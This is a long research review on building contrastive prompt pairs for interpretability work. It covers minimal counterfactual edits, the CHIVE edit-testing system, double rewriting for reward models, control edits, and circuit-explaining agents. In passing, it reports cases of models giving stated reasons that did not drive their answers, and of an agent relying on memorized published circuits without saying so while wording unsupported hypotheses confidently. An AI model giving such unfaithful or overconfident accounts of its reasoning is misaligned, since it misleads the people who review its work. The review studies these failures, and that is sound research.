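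### Too far or not far enough

The researchers first asked for a revision without mentioning its size. In a separate run, they asked for the smallest change that would work and explained how they would measure distance. OpenAI's o3 gave these results:

| Instruction | Table | Valid edits | Mean excess distance | Exact minimum found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer | Income | 100% | 0.16 | 4.3% |
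| | House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 0% |
| | Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 0% |
| Make the smallest change | Income | 50% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| | House prices | 40% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| | Heart disease | 32% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

When o3 was not told to make the smallest edit, its edits always changed its answer but overshot by up to half the width of the table. When it needed a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house 46% of the time. Across all seven models and three tables, only 2.89% of edits were the smallest that would work.

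Asking the model for minimal edits raised that figure to 14.9%, but most edits then failed to change the answer. Average validity fell from 97% to 36% on income, from 96% to 20% on house prices, and from 98% to 27% on heart disease.

The small excess distances in the lower half of the table are less impressive than they look because they exclude failed edits. A model that always makes a tiny change will succeed only when the input was already close to the boundary, so its successes will have a low excess distance. Mayne and colleagues saw this pattern in the edits.

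The trade-off persisted with three other distance measures, twenty rewordings of each instruction, and a higher temperature. The first two checks covered only Llama 3.3 70B.

### Why the edits missed

Instability in the model's answers, which would leave no fixed boundary to find, does not seem to explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times, 91.4% of those edits failed under every wording.

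Difficulty with the distance measure can't be the whole explanation either. Given four candidate houses, o3 picked the one closest to the original every time, and two reasoning models from DeepSeek did so at least 98% of the time. The other four models were right 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their errors.

The remaining explanation is that the models didn't work out how they would answer the revised question. The researchers read 30 samples of written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 70B and found no attempt to do so. The model reasoned about house prices in general, for example that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. Giving it a six-step plan that included predicting its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

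All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The more capable of the seven weren't clearly better at the task.

Larger models did succeed more often in a later experiment on ordinary text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews so that the model's own verdict would switch between positive and negative. The smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. The models also edited passages from a test of whether one statement follows from another. Across both tasks, each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

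These models are also fairly old, and an edit counts as a success as long as it changed the answer. Kalyvas and colleagues could measure how much of the original text was kept, but not how far each edit was from the smallest one possible. One of their sample edits turns "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This edit replaces all three criticisms, though replacing one or two might have been enough, and shortens the sentence by three words.

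They also tried having the model list the words behind its answer and then edit only those. This usually kept the edited text closer to the original. It changed the answer more often than the plain instruction did in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task, and less often in the other nine. For the three largest Qwen models, it lowered the success rate on both tasks. With the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the share of text preserved rose from 0.74 to 0.90, while the success rate fell from 92% to 82%. This trade-off is milder than the one in the tables.

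### Edits to real conversations

Instead of relying on a model's account of itself, a generator can try an edit and see what happens. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that does this with prompts from real users. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run the target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from a public collection of chatbot conversations.
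2. **Screen.** Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** Have an agent, also running on Opus, suggest causes and test them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, the target model produces 30 new responses, and another model applies the same yes-or-no question to all of them.
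4. **Verify.** Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep only the investigations with high scores.

The effect of an edit is the change in how often the behaviour occurs. Because the question stays fixed, results from different edits are directly comparable. A full investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees, not counting the cost of running the target model.

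In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained some code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent suspected the parameter names and tried several edits:

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
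|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "min", to "offset" | 7% |
| Rename both "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename only "max", to "a" | 17% |
| Rename both "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% |
| Rename both "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Remove the surrounding code | 93% |

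Renaming both parameters had the largest effect, but renaming "min" alone removed nearly all the errors. The agent found this smaller edit by testing it, which the models in the table experiments could not do.

### How often edits work

Karvonen and colleagues don't report what share of all the edits changed the target's behaviour. In the randomNum investigation, five of the nine edits changed the error rate by at least 50 percentage points, two by 15 or less, and the other two by amounts in between. But this is a single example that they chose to illustrate the method.

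The main experiments used up to two edits per investigation that changed the rate by at least 50 points and up to two that changed it by no more than 15. The two groups were then balanced, so the even split does not show how often an agent's proposals succeed.

Two of their quality checks would also be useful for contrastive pairs. In one, an agent received a description of each edit, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and had to reproduce the edit's effect on the target model. About 90% of edits passed. If an effect disappears when the agent words the same change differently, the original wording probably caused it. In the other, a judge model flagged about 10% of edits for changing more than one thing, sometimes by accident in a long prompt.

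### Predicting the result without running it

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether a strong model could predict which edits would work. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and a description of the edit, and estimated the probability that the behaviour would change by at least 30 points. AUROC here is the chance of rating an effective edit above an ineffective one, and guessing would score 0.5. On edits for Gemma, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.81, GPT-5.5 scored 0.82 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79.

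Opus classified 73% of the effective edits and 74% of the ineffective ones correctly, after borderline cases were left out. These scores are well above chance but too low to replace the experiment. One edit it misjudged replaced "Crew" with "Fans" in the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma had responded to the original headline with a story about the actor's secret charity work. Opus gave a 34% chance that the edit would matter, but the charity story disappeared.

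Three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as lists of features didn't improve the predictions. The researchers ruled out activation patching because it was too close to running the experiment.

A model's stated reasons can also point to the wrong edit. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was listed first, citing its popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A generator using the stated reason would have changed the show's popularity instead of its position.

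Evidence is mixed on whether the target model has any advantage in predicting its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the results of such edits. Each model became much better at predicting itself, but the other model did just as well when trained on the same data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a clear advantage for Qwen3.6-27B over two larger models with the same training (AUROC of 0.91, against 0.68 and 0.65). But most of its tests involved detecting whether the model had misbehaved in a finished conversation, not predicting whether an edit would change the outcome.

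In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a target model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its answers to similar questions, with 11% to 37% fewer mistakes. These explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But 5% to 15% of the target model's explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. A target model may therefore be a good source of ideas for edits, provided that someone tests them.

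### Edit size and patching

An edit that is too large can make patching mark extra components as important. If a prompt changes from an ordinary house to the largest one in the table, components that read the area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors will all have different activations. EAP scores any of them that affect the answer, even if changing the area alone would have been enough to change it. The scores are correct for that pair, but they don't isolate the effect of area. EAP's linear estimate also tends to be less accurate when the activations in the two runs differ more.

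Heimersheim and Nanda advise exploring with narrow edits for a related reason. Noising tends to flag many components, and using a narrow range of prompts reduces the number.

Several experiments confirm that the contrast affects which components a search finds, though none of them isolates the size of a text edit:

- In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing the strength of added noise changed the circuit in GPT-2 small.
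- In *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, different corruptions found a shared core of components, and some added others.
- In *CircuitSteer* (2026), replacing the contrasting prompts with unrelated web text left an overlap of only 0.07 between the old and new sets of edges, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Like a paraphrase, an edit that is too small leaves too little gap between the two prompts for a reliable patching score.

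The smallest edit also doesn't necessarily produce a minimal pair. In the heart disease table, making a patient five years older and raising cholesterol by one step has a Gower's distance of 0.05, while changing only the patient's sex has a distance of 0.25. If both edits change the answer, the first is smaller, but the pair is confounded because two features differ. Someone studying how the model uses the patient's sex would need the second.

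The smallest edit may also make the new answer only slightly more probable than the original. A somewhat larger change to the same property could then give a clearer contrast.

A practical approach would be to start with an edit that works and undo its parts one at a time, running the target model after each step and keeping the reversal if the answer still changes. In the film review, this would show whether the edit had to remove all three criticisms. The result might not be the smallest possible edit, but undoing any one of its remaining parts would bring back the original answer. When the answer is a single token, each test takes one run of the model.

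Neither Mayne, Kearns and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues searched for circuits, so it is still unknown how much such edits would improve a circuit. The models in the table experiments had to predict their own answers unaided, so their low success rates don't show how well a generator that can query the target model would do.

CHIVE's edits would need further work before anyone could use them for patching. CHIVE doesn't require the original and edited prompts to have equal token counts, and many of the behaviours it studies, such as a comedy turning into a story of psychological decline, have no single answer token from which to calculate a logit difference. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) avoids the need for a single answer token by learning a change to one layer's activations that reproduces a prompt edit's effect on every token of a fixed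 response. This links a change in behaviour to the model's internal state, but doesn't identify which heads and connections produce the behaviour change.

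## Rewrites that change more than the intended property

An edit of the right size can still change properties other than the intended one. Suppose a researcher studying sentiment asks a generator to make a negative film review positive. The generator replaces the criticism with praise, but it also corrects two typos, shortens a sentence and drops the slang. The pair is confounded, so patching will find components that respond to spelling, length or tone as well as those that respond to sentiment.

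Telling the generator to change only the intended property isn't enough to prevent other changes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to change one property of a text and nothing else, but it still corrected typos almost every time. In one case, it only had to make a review start with a vowel, but it changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend", which turned a current partner into a former one.

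### Rewriting away and back

Reber and colleagues study reward models, which score responses so that developers can train language models to give responses people prefer. They want to measure how much a property, such as positive sentiment, changes the score. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses in a dataset won't isolate the effect of sentiment if the negative ones also contain more typos. Comparing each response with a rewritten version removes that problem but creates another, because only the rewrite has the stylistic patterns of the model that generated it.

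Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the property, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Suppose the property adds 1.0 to the score, and the generator's tidying adds 0.6:

| Text | Has the property | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 3.0 |
| Rewrite | No | 3.0 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 2.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | 2.6 + 1.0 = 3.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 0.4, less than half the true effect. Comparing the two rewrites gives 3.6 − 2.6 = 1.0. The second rewrite doesn't add another 0.6 because the text is already tidy.

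To write this as a formula, let $w$ be 1 if the original text $y$ has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite that sets the property to $w$, and $R$ the reward model's score. The estimate for one text is

$$\delta = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w = 0 \end{cases}$$

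Averaging $\delta$ over the texts that originally had the property gives the property's effect on such texts, and averaging over the rest gives its effect on texts that lacked it. These effects can differ, so Reber and colleagues report both, along with an overall average weighted by the size of each group.

These averages are provably correct in expectation under two assumptions. The first is that the generator's unintended changes follow the same distribution whichever way it is rewriting, though they can vary from one rewrite to the next. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts, one that depends on the property and everything the generator leaves alone, and one that depends on whatever the generator changes by accident. The accidental part then has the same expected value for both rewrites, so subtracting one score from the other cancels it in expectation and leaves only the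 effect of the property.

### Experiments with a known answer

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed a property whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model, and then added typos only to the reviews that start with one. One of these reviews, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and removed the typos in the process, and the result scored −5.6. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

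The same thing happened across the dataset. As the researchers added more typos, the single rewrite and the plain comparison of averages both showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the penalty estimated with the double rewrite stayed near zero.

This experiment suits the method well, since a generator that always corrects typos meets the first assumption. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, which measured how the length of a review affects a sentiment classifier. The researchers varied the correlation between length and positive sentiment in the data from none to perfect. Single and double rewrites both gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew. In a third experiment, on helpfulness, the true effect was unknown but should have stayed constant as the researchers changed how often helpful responses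 were also complex. Both kinds of rewriting gave nearly constant estimates, and those from the double rewrite varied less.

Reber and colleagues also applied the method to several leading reward models. The plain comparison of averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known preference of reward models for long responses may be mainly a product of the plain comparison. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60.

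### When the artefacts don't match

The correction fails when the two rewrites contain different amounts of the generator's artefacts. In the worked example, suppose that tidying adds 0.6 to the score when the property is removed, but only 0.2 remains after the property is restored. The first rewrite still scores 2.6, but the second scores 3.2, so the estimate is 0.6. Starting from texts without the property also gives 0.6, so it doesn't help.

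There is some evidence that rewriting works better for adding a property than for removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model scored the quality of direct rewrites out of 10, averaging 9.38 for additions and 7.97 for removals. A second judge gave 9.44 and 8.43. These scores measure overall quality, so they don't show how much the unintended changes differ, but they are a reason to doubt the first assumption.

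Artefacts can also build up across rewrites. If the second rewrite added another 0.6, the text would score 4.2 and the estimate would be 1.6. In this case, including texts that started without the property does help, because they would give an estimate of 0.4, and the average over equal numbers of both kinds is the correct 1.0.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this build-up by having models edit a document and then undo the edit. On a scale where 100 means a perfect reconstruction, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2 after one round trip and 90.1 after two. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8 and 93.5. The documents were thousands of tokens long and the edits were complicated, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and merging it again, so a one-sentence prompt should suffer much less. Still, both models did further damage on the second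 round trip, whereas with typos the damage stops after the first pass.

The second assumption fails if tidiness changes the size of the property's effect. Suppose sentiment has an effect of 1.0 in a messy review but only 0.5 in a tidy one. The double rewrite then gives 0.5, which is correct for tidy reviews but not for the messy originals.

The property also has to be present in the original text. When GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive, and then rewrite the result to be negative, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues check for such cases by reading samples.

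Later work doesn't always use the correction. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on single rewrites and acknowledges that these rewrites only approximate texts in which one property has changed.

### Double rewriting for contrastive pairs

Nobody appears to have tested double rewriting on circuits. To apply it, a researcher would use the generator's first rewrite as the corrupted prompt and its second as the clean prompt, and discard the original. If the generator has corrected the same typos in both, components that detect typos will have similar activations on both prompts, so EAP will give them low scores.

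Patching is harder to correct than an average score, though. Suppose each rewrite has an independent one-in-two chance of containing an extra comma. Over many texts, the effect of the comma on the reward cancels. But in half of the pairs, only one prompt has the comma, so every token after it is misaligned and the pair is unusable for EAP. Double rewriting would therefore help most with changes that the generator makes every time.

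The new clean prompt also needs checking, because the target model may not show the behaviour on it. The resulting circuit describes how the model handles text that a generator has rewritten twice, which may differ from how it handles the original text.

Another option needs only one rewrite per pair. If the generated text is the positive prompt in half the pairs and the negative prompt in the other half, tidier text is paired with each answer equally often. With the sign correction that Feldhus and colleagues used, the scores of a component that detects only tidiness should tend to cancel, while those of a component that detects sentiment add up. This works only if the generator tidies text equally when rewriting from positive to negative and from negative to positive, and if the researcher averages signed scores.

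For short prompts, it is better to prevent unintended changes than to correct them. The generator can name the words to replace and a program can replace them, which leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, including its typos. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* uses a program to write the whole pair, so there are no rewriting habits to correct. Double rewriting is more useful for properties that are spread over a whole text, such as politeness or complexity.

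The double rewrite can be used to test the generator even if nobody uses it as a clean prompt. If the generator changes only the intended property, the original and the double rewrite should get about the same score. Reber and colleagues found that the distribution of rewards shifted noticeably after two sentiment rewrites. For a contrastive pair, the equivalent test compares the target model's logit difference on the original prompt and the double rewrite. A large gap shows that something else has changed, but changes that offset each other could also leave a small gap.

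### Control edits

Another way to detect confounding is to make an edit that shouldn't matter and see whether it has the same effect as the intended edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues did this with 919 medical exam questions in *Compared to What?* (2026). Swapping the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer to 14.9% of the questions, and paraphrasing one sentence changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the first figure alone isn't good evidence of gender bias.

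A control paraphrase has to change about as many tokens as the edit under study. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of medical cases, a small Llama model changed its answer to one of the questions 6% of the time, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. They therefore asked a language model for paraphrases that changed almost the same share of tokens as that edit, allowing up to 50 attempts for each.

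They then repeated an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to a patient's gender and writing style. Only five of 120 comparisons with matched paraphrases showed a significant effect. All five involved colourful language and the smaller of two models, and none involved gender.

A control this strict might hide real effects, so they tested it on one change that should affect the answer and one that shouldn't. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer changed 87% of the time for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. When they made the patient a year older and asked the same question, four of their five measures showed no significant effect on the smaller model, and the fifth was borderline. The method also found a known bias in Qwen3-32B when the model had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the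 person female lowered the logit of "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, so the effect would have seemed negligible if they had only counted changed answers. The logit difference used in patching is better at detecting such shifts.

A paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against treating a failed test as proof that the property has no effect.

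Running the same prompt twice is a weaker control than comparing the edit with paraphrases. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the output more than random sampling did, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a study of gender bias in emergency medicine, repeats 500 unchanged cases to measure random variation. It also includes a more informative control, two extra versions that separate the patient's gender from their first name, because the main edit changes both. One version keeps the name Keisha and changes only the gender, while the other changes Keisha to Aaliyah and keeps the gender.

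A control edit for patching would produce a second corrupted prompt with the same answer as the clean one. The usual patching score is unreliable for such pairs, so researchers would have to compare the unscaled changes in logit difference. Suppose copying a head's activation from the negative review into the positive one lowers the logit difference by 0.50, and copying it from a reworded positive review lowers it by 0.45. Most of that head's apparent effect would then come from the rewording. If the reworded review lowered the logit difference by only 0.05, the head would be a much better candidate for the sentiment circuit.

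The comparison has to cover each component's contribution as well as the final answer, because a paraphrase can leave the answer unchanged while raising one head's contribution and lowering another's.

As a related control, Feldhus and colleagues reworded the instructions in their text-grading prompts and searched for the circuits again. The new circuits overlapped the originals about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other. Only renaming the field labels in the prompt reduced the overlap noticeably. This shows that the circuits don't depend much on the wording of the instructions. But both prompts in a pair contain the same instructions, so the test can't detect differences between the two reviews, where a generator's tendencies would appear.

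### Several corruptions and a second generator

A researcher can also corrupt the same clean prompt several times. One rewrite might call the film dull, another badly acted and a third a waste of money. A component that responds to sentiment should matter in all three pairs, so one that matters only when the rewrite mentions money is probably responding to something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* supports this approach by treating a component's score as a random variable that depends on both the clean prompt and the way the corrupted one is made. On this view, a score from one corruption is a single sample, and reporting the average score over several corruptions and how much the scores vary would be more informative.

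Using a second generator might reveal an unintended change that the first one makes in all its rewrites, such as correcting every typo. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) used two generators to test whether activation steering that makes a model refuse a harmful request also makes it refuse similar harmless ones. Mistral Large wrote the similar prompts, and the researchers repeated the evaluation with prompts from GPT-4o. Some scores changed and some methods with close scores swapped places, but the ranking of the steering methods was otherwise the same.

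That is reassuring for benchmarks that average over many prompts, but it is weaker evidence about circuits, where the search chooses among thousands of edges and many near the cut-off have similar scores. A change that only swaps close competitors in a ranking of four methods could add or remove many edges in a circuit.

Two generators can also make the same unintended change, such as correcting typos. Replacing one with the other then leaves the typo-detecting components in the circuit. A control edit, in which either generator paraphrases the prompt, would reveal these components because the paraphrase would also correct the typos.

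## Agents that design their own contrasts

Every control in the previous section depends on someone guessing what else an edit might have changed. An agent could do some of this guessing by running an experiment on the target model and choosing its next inputs based on the result. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes one such agent, HyVE (short for "hypothesize, validate, explain"). HyVE is given a list of the components in a circuit, so it doesn't search for circuits itself, and has to work out what each component does.

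### Circuits with a known answer

To grade such an agent, researchers need circuits whose workings they already know. Khan and colleagues therefore built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 tiny transformers whose circuits contain 163 components in total. The transformers came from an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, which compiled short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting into transformers. InterpBench then retrained each transformer so that its weights looked more natural while each step of the program stayed in a known component.

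Khan and colleagues traced every component back to its step in the program, then gave it a one-sentence description and one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at a single position | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP layer | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects whether a token has some property | MLP layer | 15 |
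| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

### One component through the loop

One of the transformers reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For c, x, a, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit consists of an MLP layer and a later attention head.

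With Claude Sonnet 4.6 running the agent, HyVE began by recording the MLP layer's output for the letters x, a, b and c. The output for x was about 2.65 away from the others, while those for a, b and c were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. The agent proposed that the layer detects whether a letter is x. To test this, it replaced the layer's output for an x with its output for another letter, and then did the reverse. The normalised effects were 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would be a complete switch. The agent accepted the hypothesis and later correctly tagged the layer as an indicator.

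The agent had to choose contrasting inputs twice, first for recording and then for patching. If it had recorded only a, b and c, it would have seen almost no variation. In the patch, replacing x with c changes the correct output from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 0, 0, 0. Replacing a with b doesn't change the correct output, so that patch would have revealed little on its own.

These choices were easy because each letter is one token, any string of letters is a valid input, and a program calculates the right output. Most of the conditions for a good pair therefore hold automatically, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

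The agent correctly described the attention head as computing the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the x's. The head attends equally to all the letters so far and averages the MLP layer's signals. For x, c, x, c, the signals are 1, 0, 1 and 0, which average to 1/2, whereas attending only to the x's would give 1. The agent tested its description by replacing the head's output with its average output and measuring the effect at different running fractions. This could show that the head was necessary, but not how it spread its attention. Comparing the head's attention to x's with its attention to other letters would have exposed the error.

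HyVE allows three hypotheses per component and five attempts at running code in each stage. When a test refutes a hypothesis, the agent has to propose another that takes the result into account. The agent sees the five tags only after it finishes testing, so that they don't limit its hypotheses.

### What the scores measure

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored the written descriptions, including their own, and the lower score counted.

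| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. A rule that calls every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%, without running the model. Qwen3-Coder barely beat that, and Claude beat it by 15 percentage points. The description scores are more informative, and the best is only 0.59.

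Identifying the task doesn't necessarily require understanding the circuit either. HyVE receives examples of inputs and outputs, and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Someone who saw 2, 4, 6 become 6, 12, 18 might guess the rule without looking inside the model.

The experiments did help, though. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Gemini's task score fell from 83% to 69% and Claude's from 75% to 65%. Both models' tag scores fell by 6 or 7 points.

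Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also attempted 31 of the tasks without HyVE's fixed sequence of stages. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on the model's activations in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. An agent with no fixed procedure may therefore give the right answer without using a contrast.

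### Plans, code and unfinished tests

Khan and colleagues read HyVE's work on 17 components to find out where it went wrong. Its observations mostly supported its hypotheses. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94 out of 2 on this criterion, while Qwen3-Coder averaged 1.41.

The plans for testing those hypotheses were weaker. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71 out of 2, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen3-Coder 0.71. The two human raters often disagreed about these plans, so small differences in score mean little. A common fault in the examples is testing whether a component matters when the hypothesis is about what the component does.

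In one case, an MLP layer detected spam keywords such as "offer". The agent claimed that the layer combined information from earlier words, and planned to test this by patching the layer at the spam words and switching off one neuron. Either intervention could lower performance whether or not earlier words mattered. A better contrast would have kept "offer" and changed the words before it.

In another case, the model multiplied each number by the length of the sequence, and one layer calculated that length. The agent guessed that this layer transformed each number separately, and planned to switch off the layer's most active neurons. The useful contrast is the same number in sequences of different lengths. For example, 2 should become 6 in the sequence 2, 4, 6, but 4 in the sequence 2, 4. The two inputs can't have equal token counts, because length is the property under study.

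Code errors also kept agents from carrying out good plans. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only about half of its code ran. Agents confused array dimensions, misused library functions and forgot that a marker at the start of the input shifts every position by one. A patch applied one position too early still returns a number, which the agent may interpret as evidence, so this mistake is harder to notice than one that stops the program. Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, and code errors are probably the easiest of these failures for them to fix.

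If a component still has no supported hypothesis after three rounds, HyVE keeps the latest guess as a tentative explanation. This happened most often with Qwen3-Coder, and more often with GPT-5.4 than with Claude or Gemini. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete tests visible to a human reviewer, because the final description can be worded just as confidently when the hypothesis was not supported.

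### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, with prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Earlier research had found a circuit for this task. The team selected ten of its components, including four that appear to carry the answer but that the model does not need.

They worked out the reference roles by hand, partly with contrastive pairs that changed one number at a time. For example, "12+30+5=" and "47+30+5=" differ only in the first number, and their tokens line up because Llama gives each of these numbers one token. When they patched one head using such pairs, the model switched to the corrupted prompt's answer 98% of the time, which identified that head as the main carrier of the first number.

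Human raters then compared the agents' descriptions with these roles:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude did its best work on a head that attends to the third number. Claude first proposed that this head was one of the main heads carrying that number, but switching it off did not lower accuracy. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup, and switched it off together with two others that carry the same number. Accuracy fell sharply, as it had in the researchers' own tests, where removing the head after the other two cut accuracy from 41% to 12%.

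Gemini was the best at identifying tasks on the benchmark but did worst here. It often relied on the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for possible next tokens, and treated a high score for the right answer as proof that the component produced it. This is risky because a component can score wrong answers almost as highly. One late MLP layer gave the right answer an average logit of 15.7 but gave each of the three numbers in the prompt about 15, and removing the layer lowered accuracy by only one point. Subtracting the score of a wrong number, as the logit difference does, would have removed most of the apparent signal.

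The agent's instructions may have encouraged the mistake. HyVE's standard instructions tell the agent that every component on the list is causally relevant. If Khan and colleagues kept that wording here, it was misleading for four of the ten components.

In both experiments, people supplied a circuit that had already been found using other contrasts. HyVE chooses contrasts to explain the circuit's components, not to find them, so it never examines a component that the earlier contrasts missed.

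### When memory passes for discovery

Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object task out of their benchmark because a language model might have memorized the published circuit. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that such memorization is a real problem. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits, along with 20 prompts for each task. They required it to run patching experiments and encouraged it to write its own counterfactual prompts.

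The agent wrote varied tests. For head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which copies the indirect object's name to the output, it changed "gave" to other verbs, reversed the order of the names, added a third person, and replaced people with organisations, as in "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". It made about 14 tool calls per component on average.

The agent could also get the token alignment wrong. In the published example run, it asked where the head attends from position 10 in three new sentences, including "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to" and "Robert and Lisa entered the room. Robert looked at". If every name is a single token, the first of these is one token longer than the second, so position 10 can't be the last word in both. The agent had a tool for checking token positions, but this request used the same position for all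 three sentences.

Haklay and colleagues scored the results by asking GPT-5 to match the agent's explanations to the published ones, which assumes that the published account is the only right one. They also tested a simpler system, in which Claude received a fixed set of results, including patches from ten randomly chosen counterfactual prompts, and explained the component in one attempt. The agent designed its own contrasts but scored no better overall than the simpler system, though the score ignores how a system reached its answer.

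Memorization could partly explain why both did well. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed by number all three heads that copy the name and all four that steer attention away from the repeated name. For the heads that detect repetition, it listed the three published ones and two extras. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized much of the circuit, so it shared this weakness, as when a generator checks its own pairs.

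The signs that Claude recognised the task were easy to miss. It never mentioned this during its analysis, usually avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. It could also guess well without remembering the published findings. When asked about a circuit for tracking which object is in which box, it said that it didn't know the findings, then gave a general account that broadly agreed with them.

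To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

$$\text{noisy result} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

If Claude were relying only on memory, noise shouldn't affect its accuracy. On the indirect-object task, accuracy barely changed up to α = 0.7 but fell substantially above that, so both systems used the results.

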